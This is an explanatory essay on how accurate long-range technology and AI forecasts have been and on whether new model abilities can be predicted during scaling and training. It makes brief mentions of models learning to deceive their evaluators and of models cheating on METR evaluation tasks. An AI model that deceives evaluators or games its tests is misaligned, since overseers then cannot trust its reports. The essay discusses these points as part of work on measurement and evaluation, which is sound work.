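The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran one of the first big forecasting surveys. In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) asked 82 experts, about half of them RAND staff or consultants, about developments up to fifty years ahead in six subjects, including scientific breakthroughs, automation and space. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of everybody's answers, and then answer again.

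The answers tend to converge over successive rounds. One question asked when people would widely accept drugs that change personality. Over three rounds, the median answer moved from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983, and the span of the middle half of the answers narrowed from 66 years to 20. Gordon and Helmer had reworded the question between rounds and the panel had changed, so they couldn't tell how much of the shift came from persuasion. Experts can also converge on a wrong answer. In *Delphi Assessment*, a critique that RAND itself published, Sackman (1974) called the method unreliable and scientifically unvalidated.

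From the answers, Gordon and Helmer drew a picture of 1984 in which people had a permanent base on the Moon, had flown past Mars and Venus, and used machines to translate languages. The median date for controlled fusion power was 1986. In a review for RAND, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, Bauman (2020) listed some of the survey's successes, such as artificial organs and oral contraceptives, but did not calculate a hit rate. The experts had expected a world population of 8 billion in 2100, but it was already close to that by 2020. Gordon and Helmer had warned that their method could not uncover unexpected breakthroughs, because it could only narrow down the dates of things that people could already extrapolate.

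Japan has the longest record of scored technology forecasts. Its government has run a Delphi survey about every five years since 1971, each looking roughly 30 years ahead. The first five surveys grew from 644 topics in 1971 to 1,149 in 1992, and each survey drew between 1,300 and 2,500 responses. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) reports that expert panels judged about 70% of the topics in these surveys to have come true at least partly. *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (Institute for Future Engineering, 2023) reports about the same figure for 1,596 topics, most of them from the sixth and seventh surveys.

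Much of that 70% consists of partial successes. An earlier *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), by the same institute, reports how each survey's forecasts had turned out about two decades later. For the 1971 survey, 28% of topics had fully come true and 36% partly. For the 1992 survey, the figures were 10% and 58%. The drop in full successes may be due to a change in the questions rather than worse forecasting. Later surveys asked more often when a technology would be in wide use, which is hard to mark as simply done or not done. The markers could also be generous. In 2009, they gave partial credit to a forecast that researchers would develop AI that mimics the brain's thought processes.

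The hit rates also ignore timing. The markers did not compare the predicted year with the actual one because the actual year was often hard to determine. A technology that arrived twenty years late could therefore still count as a success. Yokoo gives examples of predicted dates that were too early and too late. In 1977 the experts expected techniques for stopping the spread of cancer to exist by 1993. Each later survey gave a later date, and the ninth gave 2023 for a drug and 2032 for its general use. In the sixth survey the experts expected scientists to clone livestock from ordinary body cells in 2015. Scottish researchers announced Dolly the sheep in February 1997, just after the experts had answered. Yokoo blames the use of medians, which hide the few experts who foresee a breakthrough.

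Whole fields could also advance earlier or later than experts expected. In 1992, experts expected 46 developments in the life sciences to come after 2010, but 29 of them had happened at least partly by the end of 2009. In energy and in space, only one or two such developments had.

A list can also leave out the most important technology. Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025), who work at the Japanese institute that now runs the surveys, counted 14 topics that mention AI in 1992, none in 2010 and 44 in 2025. The 2010 survey came out two years before AlexNet. Hit rates don't count such omissions because they cover only the topics on the list, yet omissions would matter most if AGI depends on an idea nobody has yet.

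### One hundred innovations by the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, two of the best-known futurists of their day, published a list of 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to assess the list. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, the experts rated each forecast from 1 to 5, and Albright counted it as accurate if the average was 2 or better. About 45% met this standard. The best-rated forecasts included the pervasive use of computers in business, and the worst-rated included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

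Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the forecasts. If this means that they gave each one about a 92% chance, their average Brier score was

0.45 × (0.92 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.92 − 0)² ≈ 0.47

The forecasters would have scored 0.25 by giving every forecast a 50% chance. Their wording leaves some doubt about what they meant, but they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, at odds that imply chances of up to 83%. Muehlhauser therefore thinks they were probably more confident than that about the main list and badly overconfident.

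About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct, compared with less than about half in every other field. Albright attributes the difference to trends in computer parts. By 1967 these had been getting steadily better and cheaper for years, so forecasters could ask what people would do with computers if that continued. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* found a similar difference in 1990s forecasts for 2020. Their average accuracy was 0.76, and they were significantly more accurate for information technology than for physical technology.

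Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, also found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than the rest, though their data did not explain why. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best for predicting when. Forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late.

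These results give some support to the view that we will see AGI coming, since AI depends on computing power and has trends of its own. But most of the successful computing forecasts were about uses for better versions of existing machines. Predicting in 1967 that businesses would buy cheaper computers did not require a new idea.

### Why most long-range forecasts are hard to mark

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for reliable evidence about forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found very little. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. For example, RAND's picture of the year 2000 included "high-IQ machines", but it is unclear whether a machine that does well only on IQ tests would count. Other forecasts are precise, but nobody kept the statistics needed to check them.

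Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities. If half of someone's predictions come true, that is a good result if they were 50% confident in each but a terrible one if they were 90% confident. Researchers seldom have anything to compare the results with, and anyone can get a high hit rate by predicting easy things. Most forecasters had little reason to try hard, because nobody planned to check their answers. Even when one method clearly does better than another, researchers usually can't tell why, because they didn't randomly assign people to methods.

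The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems in a long study of political experts by asking for probabilities on questions with a fixed set of answers. Muehlhauser found that the experts' accuracy fell toward chance on longer-range forecasts, but by less than he had assumed, though people often cite the study as showing that experts do no better than chance after five years. Few of the ten-year forecasts, and none of the 25-year ones, had come due when Tetlock published in 2005.

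Some forecasts about AI will be just as hard to score. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent thought machines could already do 21.5% of the tasks that people are paid to do, and expected 40% by 2023 and 60% by 2028. The date for the 40% forecast has passed, but there is no agreed way to measure the share.

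### Dates for human-level AI

Forecasts of AGI itself are also hard to score because most are not yet due. In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions, going back to 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The predictions differed little between experts and non-experts, or between current predictions and those that had already failed.

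This suggests that the predictions contained little information about AI. "About twenty years" could be the right answer every time if the hazard rate were constant, as with the twenty-sided die, but the people in Armstrong and Sotala's collection mostly gave dates rather than probabilities, and many were confident in those dates.

Later surveys asked for probabilities. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, heard from 352 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences, about a fifth of those they contacted. They asked most of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined answer gave an even chance within 45 years. They asked the others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and the answer was 122 years. (Other accounts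 of the survey give 44 and 121.)

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation, and the date for occupations should not be later than the date for tasks. Yudkowsky thinks it was later because people make up numbers by feel and sense which answer is socially acceptable. On that account, the mention of jobs made respondents think of unemployment and give a more reassuring date.

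A reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested that the order of the questions could explain the answers. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, shop assistants, surgeons and AI researchers, and then for a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who had already said 80 years for AI researchers would want to give a later date for the last job, and an even later one for all jobs. This explanation seems at least as plausible, and researchers could test it by leaving out the earlier questions. The reader agreed that, under either explanation, the respondents had not thought about the matter for long.

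Respondents who had studied in Asia gave an even chance of machines doing every task within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had studied in North America. Answers also differed depending on whether Grace and colleagues asked how likely an event was by a given year or in what year it would reach a given likelihood, though the two questions are logically equivalent.

In the 2023 survey, the two main answers were still about 70 years apart. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 50% chance that all occupations will be fully automatable by 2116, which is 48 years earlier than the 2022 survey's estimate. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys, but if one year of news can move an estimate by about half a century, the 2022 estimate must have had little basis.

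### Milestones that have come due

The researchers did better on narrower questions. Grace and colleagues had also asked them about 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school essay, and they expected 20 of them within ten years. Patrick Levermore, of the research group Rethink Priorities, scored the forecasts in early 2023. He judged that the researchers had expected nine milestones by then, and that ten had happened. Their Brier score was 0.21, and it would have been worse if their predicted times had all been one and a half times as long, or shorter by the same factor.

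So after six years the forecasts showed little sign of bias in either direction. Mathematics has since moved much faster than the researchers expected. They gave a 50% chance that by about 2060 AI could routinely choose and prove theorems fit for the top journals. AI has not met every part of that description, but the date looks decades too late now that the Riemann hypothesis has been proved with AI, in November 2026.

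Forecasters had already underestimated AI's progress in mathematics over much shorter periods. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, arranged for experienced forecasters to predict scores on several benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and about 52% by June 2025. In late June 2022 Google announced Minerva, a model that scored 50.3%, about three years ahead of their forecast.

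They also underestimated the top score on MMLU, a test of general and professional knowledge. They expected 57%, and the best model scored 67.5%. But progress was slower than they expected on a test of whether image classifiers could resist deliberate attempts to fool them.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran a larger tournament in 2022 with 89 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier tournaments) and 80 experts on AI and other possible threats to humanity. They debated in teams and gave probabilities for events up to 2100. In 2025 the institute scored the questions that had come due, including four on AI. The table gives the probability each group had given to what actually happened.

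| Result by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for high-school students, which was enough for gold. The median superforecaster had expected this in 2035 and the median expert in 2030. The superforecasters had given it a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. Those forecasts have Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, both close to the worst possible score of 1.

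The forecasters who did best on the questions whose outcomes are known did not hold noticeably different views about the risk of human extinction from the other forecasters, so short-term accuracy did not help settle the long-term disagreement.

Christiano and Yudkowsky had bet on the same event. They wanted a question on which their views of AI progress gave different predictions, and in late 2021 they settled on whether an AI would win Olympiad gold by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave it at least 16% and Christiano about 8%. Yudkowsky won, but both had thought a gold unlikely, and the result is only weak evidence about their wider disagreement. Because Yudkowsky's probability was twice Christiano's, someone who had thought the two equally likely to have the better model of AI should now favour Yudkowsky's by two to one. If no AI had won gold, the same person should have favoured Christiano's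 by 0.92 to 0.84, or about 1.1 to one.

Some predictions of very fast progress have also been scored. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. In February 2026 the project's forecasters found that the measures they could quantify had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. At the start of 2025, AI Digest, which explains AI trends to the public, asked several hundred people to predict where AI would stand at the end of that year. They came fairly close on benchmark scores, but expected only about half the revenue that the leading AI companies earned.

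Since then, some forecasts have again underestimated the pace of progress. Cotra, who had done well in AI Digest's survey, forecast time horizons in January 2026 and by March thought her forecast was much too low.

### Which way the errors lean

A reader who looks only at AI events that have already happened will conclude that forecasters predict them too late, even if they don't. Suppose each of 100 events has a constant hazard rate that gives it an even chance of happening within ten years. Forecasters who know this will give a median of ten years for every event. After five years, about 29 of the events (1 − 0.5^0.5 ≈ 29%) will have happened, all of them earlier than the median forecast, even though the forecasts were correct.

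In 2021, Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from volunteers, had 41 questions about when an AI event would occur. Seven of the events had happened, six of them earlier than forecasters expected. The other 34 had not yet happened, and including them changes the overall result.

| Forecast chance that the event would have happened by then | Questions | Events that had happened |
|---|---|---|
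| At least 75% | 5 | 2 |
| 50% to 75% | 2 | 1 |
| 25% to 50% | 4 | 1 |
| Under 25% | 30 | 3 |

Forecasters expected about seven events across the 11 questions in the top three rows, and four happened. If anything, they expected events too soon, although one of the unresolved questions may deserve to count as a success.

The first scoring of Japan's 1971 survey had a similar flaw. Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy scored 530 of the 644 topics. It included the topics that experts had expected before 1991, as well as topics expected later that had already come true, but left out the later ones that had not. This raised the hit rate to 64%, although the successes made up only about 53% of the full list. The fairest figure would have counted only the topics expected before 1991.

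Questions with a fixed date avoid this problem, because somebody has to score each one when its date arrives. Metaculus had 41 such questions about whether an AI development would happen by a set date, usually only a few months away. Forecasters expected 17 or 18 of the developments, and 11 happened. If the questions were independent, a shortfall that large would occur by chance about 2.5% of the time. But a slow year for AI can delay many developments at once, which weakens the evidence that forecasters tend to expect them too soon.

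Steinhardt's questions and the Forecasting Research Institute's also had fixed dates, so early resolution can't explain why those forecasters underestimated the pace of progress. Their forecasts on mathematics were three to ten years too late. These errors are closer to one large surprise than to four independent ones, because the same few models set the records on MATH, MMLU and the Olympiad. A forecaster who did not foresee how quickly language models would learn to reason would have missed all of them.

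The scored forecasts erred in both directions. Metaculus forecasters expected slightly too much progress before 2021, most forecasters expected far too little in mathematics between 2021 and 2025, and the boldest forecasters expected too much of 2025. A fixed correction, such as moving every date three years earlier, would have improved some of these forecasts and worsened others.

Overconfidence is a more consistent problem. Metaculus also had 16 resolved AI questions that asked for a number, and for each one forecasters gave a range that should have contained the answer half the time. Only two of the 16 answers fell inside those ranges. Progress was faster than expected on eight questions and slower on the other eight. By March 2023 the site's combined forecasts on AI had an average Brier score of 0.23, compared with 0.15 for all subjects, so on AI they were only a little better than saying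 50% every time, which scores 0.25. A forecaster who wants to allow for a capability jump would do better to widen the range of dates than to move the middle of it.

### AI models as forecasters of research

Researchers have begun to test whether language models can predict the results of experiments. Luo and colleagues (2024) gave models and neuroscientists two versions of the summary of a published study, one with altered results, and asked which was real. The models were right 81% of the time on average, compared with 63% for the neuroscientists. Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorised the studies.

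Hewitt and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments in the social sciences. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The correlation was slightly higher for studies that were still unpublished when OpenAI trained the model, so memorization can't explain the result.

Wen and colleagues (2025) tried the same with AI research. They tested whether models and human experts could predict which of two competing ideas for improving an AI system would score better on a set of benchmarks. They trained a version of GPT-4.1 for the task and let it look up earlier papers. It was right 77% of the time on ideas published after its training data ended. On a smaller set of ideas in language processing, it was right 64% of the time, while human experts were right 49% of the time, no better than chance. Leading models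 without the special training also did no better than chance.

In all three tests, models that are now more than a year old predicted only the results of experiments that had already been designed. This is the kind of conditional prediction that Popper accepted. A developer could use a model that is good at this to identify which of ten known ideas is most likely to work, and so shorten the search for a missing step toward AGI, but the model would give no warning of an idea that nobody had proposed.

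## Whether new abilities can be predicted as models grow

Before each expensive training run, AI developers have to forecast what the finished model will be able to do. They can predict its average error quite accurately, but its abilities are harder to predict. A model's abilities could jump even while its average error falls smoothly.

### What a scaling law leaves out

The error in a scaling law measures how badly a model guesses the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in ordinary text. If the model gives the correct token a probability p, its error on that token is −ln p. That is zero when the model is certain and right, and about 2.3 when it gave the correct token only a 10% chance. In the formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, L is the average of these errors. Adding parameters (the adjustable values that N counts) or training data (D) shrinks the last two terms, but no amount of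 either removes E. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so a developer who divides a budget of compute C between them in the best way gets

L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α + β))

If α and β are both 0.3, ten times as much compute removes about 29% of the avoidable error.

An average like this can completely hide a new ability. Suppose one token in a million depends on adding three-digit numbers. If a model learns to add and its error on those tokens falls from 5 to 0, its average error falls by only 0.000005. Thousands of abrupt gains like this, at different times, could add up to a smooth curve, as they could in MIT's study of office tasks.

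### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of abilities that were absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. They argued that nobody could have predicted these "emergent abilities" by extrapolating from the smaller models. Three-digit addition became the best-known example. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, cite scores of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion.

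Another of the examples is more worrying for forecasters. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. OpenAI's researchers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the reason. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same general design, with about eight times as much compute, and it beat chance. Even the researchers who built GPT-3 could not tell whether the ability needed a new idea or just a bigger model, and people disagree about the same question for AGI.

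In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of these jumps came from how researchers had scored the answers. More than 92% of the emergent abilities researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the whole answer is exactly right, and the other only if the model's top choice is correct. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored GPT-3's sums by how many digits were wrong, the same answers showed steady improvement from small models to large ones. When they asked many more questions, they found that even the small models got a few sums completely right. They also produced artificial jumps in image models, which nobody had thought of as having emergent abilities, by counting an image as correct only if its error was below a cutoff.

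Critics replied that a smooth score can improve for reasons unrelated to the ability. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) makes this objection to the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used for multiple-choice tests. The score adds up the squared errors on all the options, so lower is better. If each of four options is correct equally often, a model that always chooses the first with complete confidence averages 1.5. A model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, though it knows no more about the questions than the first model does. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), lists tasks that still show abrupt changes under the smoother measures, including modular arithmetic and translation from the phonetic alphabet.

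Schaeffer and colleagues claimed that some reported emergent abilities were illusions, not that real ones were impossible. They seem to be right about arithmetic, but they found the smooth measures after the jumps had happened, and a forecaster needs to find them beforehand. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that the models' error on six of the emergent tasks fell steadily while their scores stayed near chance, but they could not use this trend to predict at what size the scores would rise.

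### When a jump follows from simple arithmetic

Suppose a task needs 50 correct steps in a row, and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of completing the task is p⁵⁰. Raising p from 90% to 99% raises this chance from about 0.5% to about 60%. The number of steps the model can complete half the time is ln 0.5 / ln p. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to explain how small gains in accuracy can produce large gains in time horizon.

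| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing 50 steps | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 7 |
| 95% | 7.7% | 14 |
| 98% | 36.4% | 34 |
| 99% | 60.5% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 95.1% | 693 |

A developer can predict a jump in success on a long task by measuring the error rate on single steps. If each tenfold increase in compute halves that rate, from 10% to 5%, then 2.5% and 1.25%, success on a task that requires 50 correct steps rises from 0.5% to 8%, 28% and 53%. Someone who tested single steps in the first two models could have forecast the fourth model's success rate. Someone who gave the first model 100 complete tasks would have had about a 60% chance of seeing no successes, and might have concluded that the model could not do the task.

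The forecast fails if one of the 50 steps requires something the model cannot do at all. The success rate then stays at zero, however accurate the model becomes on the other 49, and jumps when it learns that step. The forecast is also sensitive to small errors in the estimated failure rate per step. A forecaster who expects 1% of steps to fail will predict 60% success, but if 2% fail, the actual success rate will be 36%.

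The assumption that every step is equally likely to succeed also fails for real models. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn should have an even chance of reaching turn 69 without a mistake, but the best of those tested fell below 50% within 15 turns. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, models made more mistakes in later turns, and larger models were no less affected.

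Models trained to reason at length before answering did not have this weakness. When the task required many steps in a single turn, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four without writing out its reasoning. R1, the reasoning model built on it, completed more than 100, and GPT-5 completed more than 2,100. Extrapolating from the accuracy of earlier models would not have predicted this, because the gain came from a new way of training and using models.

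### Warnings during training

Krakauer and colleagues would use "emergence" only when a network forms a new internal representation, no matter how abruptly its scores change. Some researchers have recently looked for such internal changes and studied whether they come early enough to serve as a warning.

Most of this research concerns one simple ability, copying a pattern from earlier in a text. If "Ada Lovelace" has appeared once, a model with this ability predicts "Lovelace" when "Ada" appears again. Most language models are transformers, networks whose "attention heads" select which earlier tokens to use at each point. In *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, Kendiukhov (2025) explains that copying takes two kinds of head. A previous-token head records which token came before each one, and an induction head uses that record to find what followed last time.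 In a 2022 study of 34 transformers, every model with more than one layer gained this ability quite abruptly, after training on roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

The previous-token head forms first, so it might be an early sign of the ability. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small transformers on an artificial language, varying only the random seed, which sets a network's starting values and other chance details of training. The models learned to copy after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. Models whose previous-token head passed a set strength earlier also tended to learn to copy earlier, with a nearly perfect rank correlation of 0.977. The median lead time was 975 steps, or about 15% of training.

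A rule based on the training error had the same correlation, but a median lead time of only 50 steps. A high correlation does not show that a rule can forecast, because a rule that only detects each ability as it appears can also rank the runs correctly. Howe therefore fixed the exact rule in advance and tested it on new models. The ability appeared within the predicted 300-step window in all ten runs of a wider model and in nine of ten runs on a different artificial language.

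Howe also tested for false alarms by training models that could not learn to copy. Ten were trained on a language with no repeated passages, so they had no reason to learn copying, and five had only one layer, while an induction head needs two. None set off the alarm. However, knowing the previous token had no use in that language except for copying, so the models trained without repeated text had no reason to develop the early signal either. Howe then designed a "trap" language in which knowing the previous token was useful even without copying. As Howe had predicted, the signal appeared in all ten models that could not learn to copy, giving a false alarm each time.

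A stricter rule solved this by also requiring copying to improve slightly at the same moment. It gave no false alarms in the trap language, where its median lead time was 1,900 steps, and none across all 33 models that Howe had prevented from learning to copy. With 33 cases, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%, at 95% confidence.

The gap between the signal and the ability depended on how Howe trained the models. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step, more than doubled the gap. But in 80 runs, the signal came after a fairly constant share of the wait for the ability, about 84%. If that share held for an ability that took a large model 100 days of training to acquire, the developer would have about 16 days' notice.

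### Why identical models learn at different times

Chance can affect the timing much more than it did in Howe's 30 runs. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied five sizes of Pythia, a family of public language models whose developers saved copies throughout training. The sizes ranged from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. Some of the small models never learned to continue a repeated sequence, while all ten at each of the two largest sizes did. Larger models learned earlier on average, but models of the same size learned at quite different times.

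The change was abrupt even on a smooth measure, the probability that the model gave to the correct token. That probability stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next, which is evidence that the scoring rule doesn't explain every jump. Baherwani and colleagues then took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the copy saved just after the change and put them into the copy saved just before it. With those patterns, the earlier copy could do most of what the later one could, so it had lacked little else.

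They also trained small transformers on artificial puzzles in which each answer depended on a few positions in a longer sequence. Models learned the puzzle easily when the sequences were short, but made no progress in 10,000 training steps when they were long enough. A hint about which positions to look at removed almost all of the delay. The training error stayed flat for long stretches and then dropped suddenly, and each drop matched one part of the puzzle. This fits an idea of Eric Michaud and colleagues that language models learn many separate skills abruptly, and that the smooth scaling curve is the sum of these abrupt gains.

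In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) explain how chance can make gradual progress look like a jump. The chance that a model learns a skill rises gradually with size, but each model either has the skill or lacks it. The researchers reset part of a half-billion-parameter model in 80 random ways and retrained each version on data that included multiple-choice questions. Some versions scored near zero because they never learned to answer in the right form, others did at least as well as guessing, and few scored in between. Almost every version of a model three times as large learned the form.

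Developers usually train only one model at the largest size, so they see whether that model acquired an ability but not how likely it was to do so. Suppose the chances of acquiring an ability at four successive sizes are 10%, 30%, 60% and 90%. A developer who trains one model of each size has about a 34% chance of seeing two failures followed by two successes, which would look like a threshold between the second size and the third.

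These results are compatible with Howe's. The settings of a training run may not determine when an ability will appear, but a developer who watches the right part of the network could still predict it once the run is under way. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) reports more promising results for forecasting from the start. A timing formula fitted to five Pythia models predicted onset in six others with a median error of 5%. That is a fairly easy test, because Howe found that Pythia models of different sizes, which share many training settings, all acquired copying at about the same point. It is better evidence that the formula also fitted OLMo, a model from another developer with a different design and different data.

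### From small models to large ones

A warning during training comes after the developer has paid for much of the run, so developers would rather use small models to predict beforehand what a large one will do. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related scores to average error. Only 18 (39%) improved smoothly enough to extrapolate. On the others, scores jumped, got worse, rose and fell, or showed no clear trend. The set-up also mattered. Scores on a common-sense test followed a clean trend in one study but went up and down in another, which differed in the number of answer choices, among other things.

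Newer methods do better by using more information than a final score. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, feed a model an expert's worked solution and record how highly the model ranked each token the expert used. A model that cannot solve a problem may still partly predict the expert's solution, and its predictions may improve long before it gets any answers right. The researchers used the early part of one model's training to forecast its scores on ten multiple-choice tests after about 18 times as much training. Their typical error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from average error and 5.5 for forecasts from compute. They also used tiny models to rank 25 sets of training data by the quality of the larger model each would produce. They ordered more than 85% of the pairs correctly, using about a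 hundred-thousandth of the larger model's compute.

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a neural network to extrapolate task performance. Its average error on 66 tasks was about 2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard curve. These are good results for ordinary tests, but an average over many tasks can hide a large error on the few where performance jumps. Patel and colleagues have not yet shown that their forecasts from early training work on hard reasoning problems, or for more than one model.

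Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to predict the jumps in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They gave small models extra training on a task that the models could not yet do. With more of this training, the ability appeared in smaller models. By following that trend back to zero extra training, they could in some cases predict whether models with up to four times as much compute would have the ability. If developers quadruple their compute every year, this method gives about a year of lead time for an ability somebody has thought to test.

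Small experiments are also easy to get wrong. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Scale Experiments* that scaling laws hold for models with as few as 4 million parameters, but only after a thorough search for the best training settings. They saw no trend when they tried 4 settings at each model size, and needed 256 to get an accurate one. Even then, small errors grew when they extrapolated to larger models.

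All these methods assume that the large model will be a bigger version of the small one, but developers often change other things too. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that models with similar training compute can differ widely because of the further training that developers give them afterwards. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), researchers had AI judges compare transcripts of models at work, and used the results to predict the abilities of models released about half a year later. The predictions failed in early 2025, when reasoning models arrived, and judges from before that time rated the new models too low. A forecaster looking for a jump toward AGI would most need a method to work at times like this, when developers change their approach.

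### Abilities that nobody has thought to test

The successful forecasts made during training were of simple abilities in models with at most about a billion parameters, and the researchers knew what to look for. Howe says that most abilities of concern have no known precursor. For example, nobody has identified the internal change that comes before a model learns to deceive its evaluators or plan a research project. A company training its largest model also has no comparable models that it has prevented from learning an ability, so it cannot measure how often its alarms would be false.

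A general alarm that didn't require knowing the ability in advance would help more. Howe tried to build one from patterns in the network's internal activity, and at first it seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. In a fresh test it gave false alarms, and it turned out to be detecting mostly changes Howe had made to the training. Baherwani and colleagues mention a newer method, by Sara Kangaslahti and others, that searches smooth error curves for hidden breakthroughs. A developer might use it to detect that a model had learned something abruptly, but someone would still have to work out what the model had learned and whether it mattered.

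Developers could also watch for a long list of abilities, but with 1,000 abilities and a 1% false-alarm rate for each, they could expect about ten false alarms in every training run. A shorter list of things they don't want a model to do, such as breaking into a computer network, may be more useful. They can test whether a model can do these things without knowing in advance how it would do them.

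Any list of a model's abilities will be incomplete. Wei and colleagues wrote in 2022 that researchers probably did not know everything that existing models could do, and one of their examples supports this. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, but researchers did not report until 2022 that a model of that kind could solve harder problems if a user asked it to reason step by step. People may not learn of an ability like this until some time after the model that has it is in use.

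## Whether tests would show a jump while it happens

Nobody can test a model for an ability nobody has thought of, but a model that had made a large jump would probably also do much better on existing tests. People could still miss the jump if the scores had large errors, or if the new model could pass every task in the tests.

### How an index combines benchmarks

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) points out that models as far apart as GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 were tested on different benchmarks, so their scores can't be compared directly. A capabilities index avoids this problem by using models tested on both an older and a newer benchmark to work out how much harder the newer one is.

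Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula it used to combine several mathematics benchmarks, which comes from the theory of school and psychological testing. The Epoch Capabilities Index rests on the same idea. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. A computer finds the values that best fit all the scores at once. Epoch AI then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

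Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 130, a hard one has a difficulty of 150, and a is 0.2 for both.

| Model's ability | Score on the easy benchmark | Score on the hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 50% | 2% |
| 140 | 88% | 12% |
| 150 | 98% | 50% |
| 160 | 99.8% | 88% |
| 170 | 99.97% | 98% |

The easy benchmark measures the step from 130 to 140 well but barely registers the step from 150 to 160. The hard benchmark measures that later step well but barely registers gains beyond 170. At that point, a few badly written questions could move a model's estimated ability by ten points, and somebody has to add a harder test.

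### Where the errors in time horizons come from

METR's time horizons depend on how long people take to do the tasks. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, and for most tasks it averages the times of those who succeed, using the geometric mean. A model then gets six attempts at each task, or about 1,000 attempts in all. Staff look for attempts in which the model cheated and correct the scores. The whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

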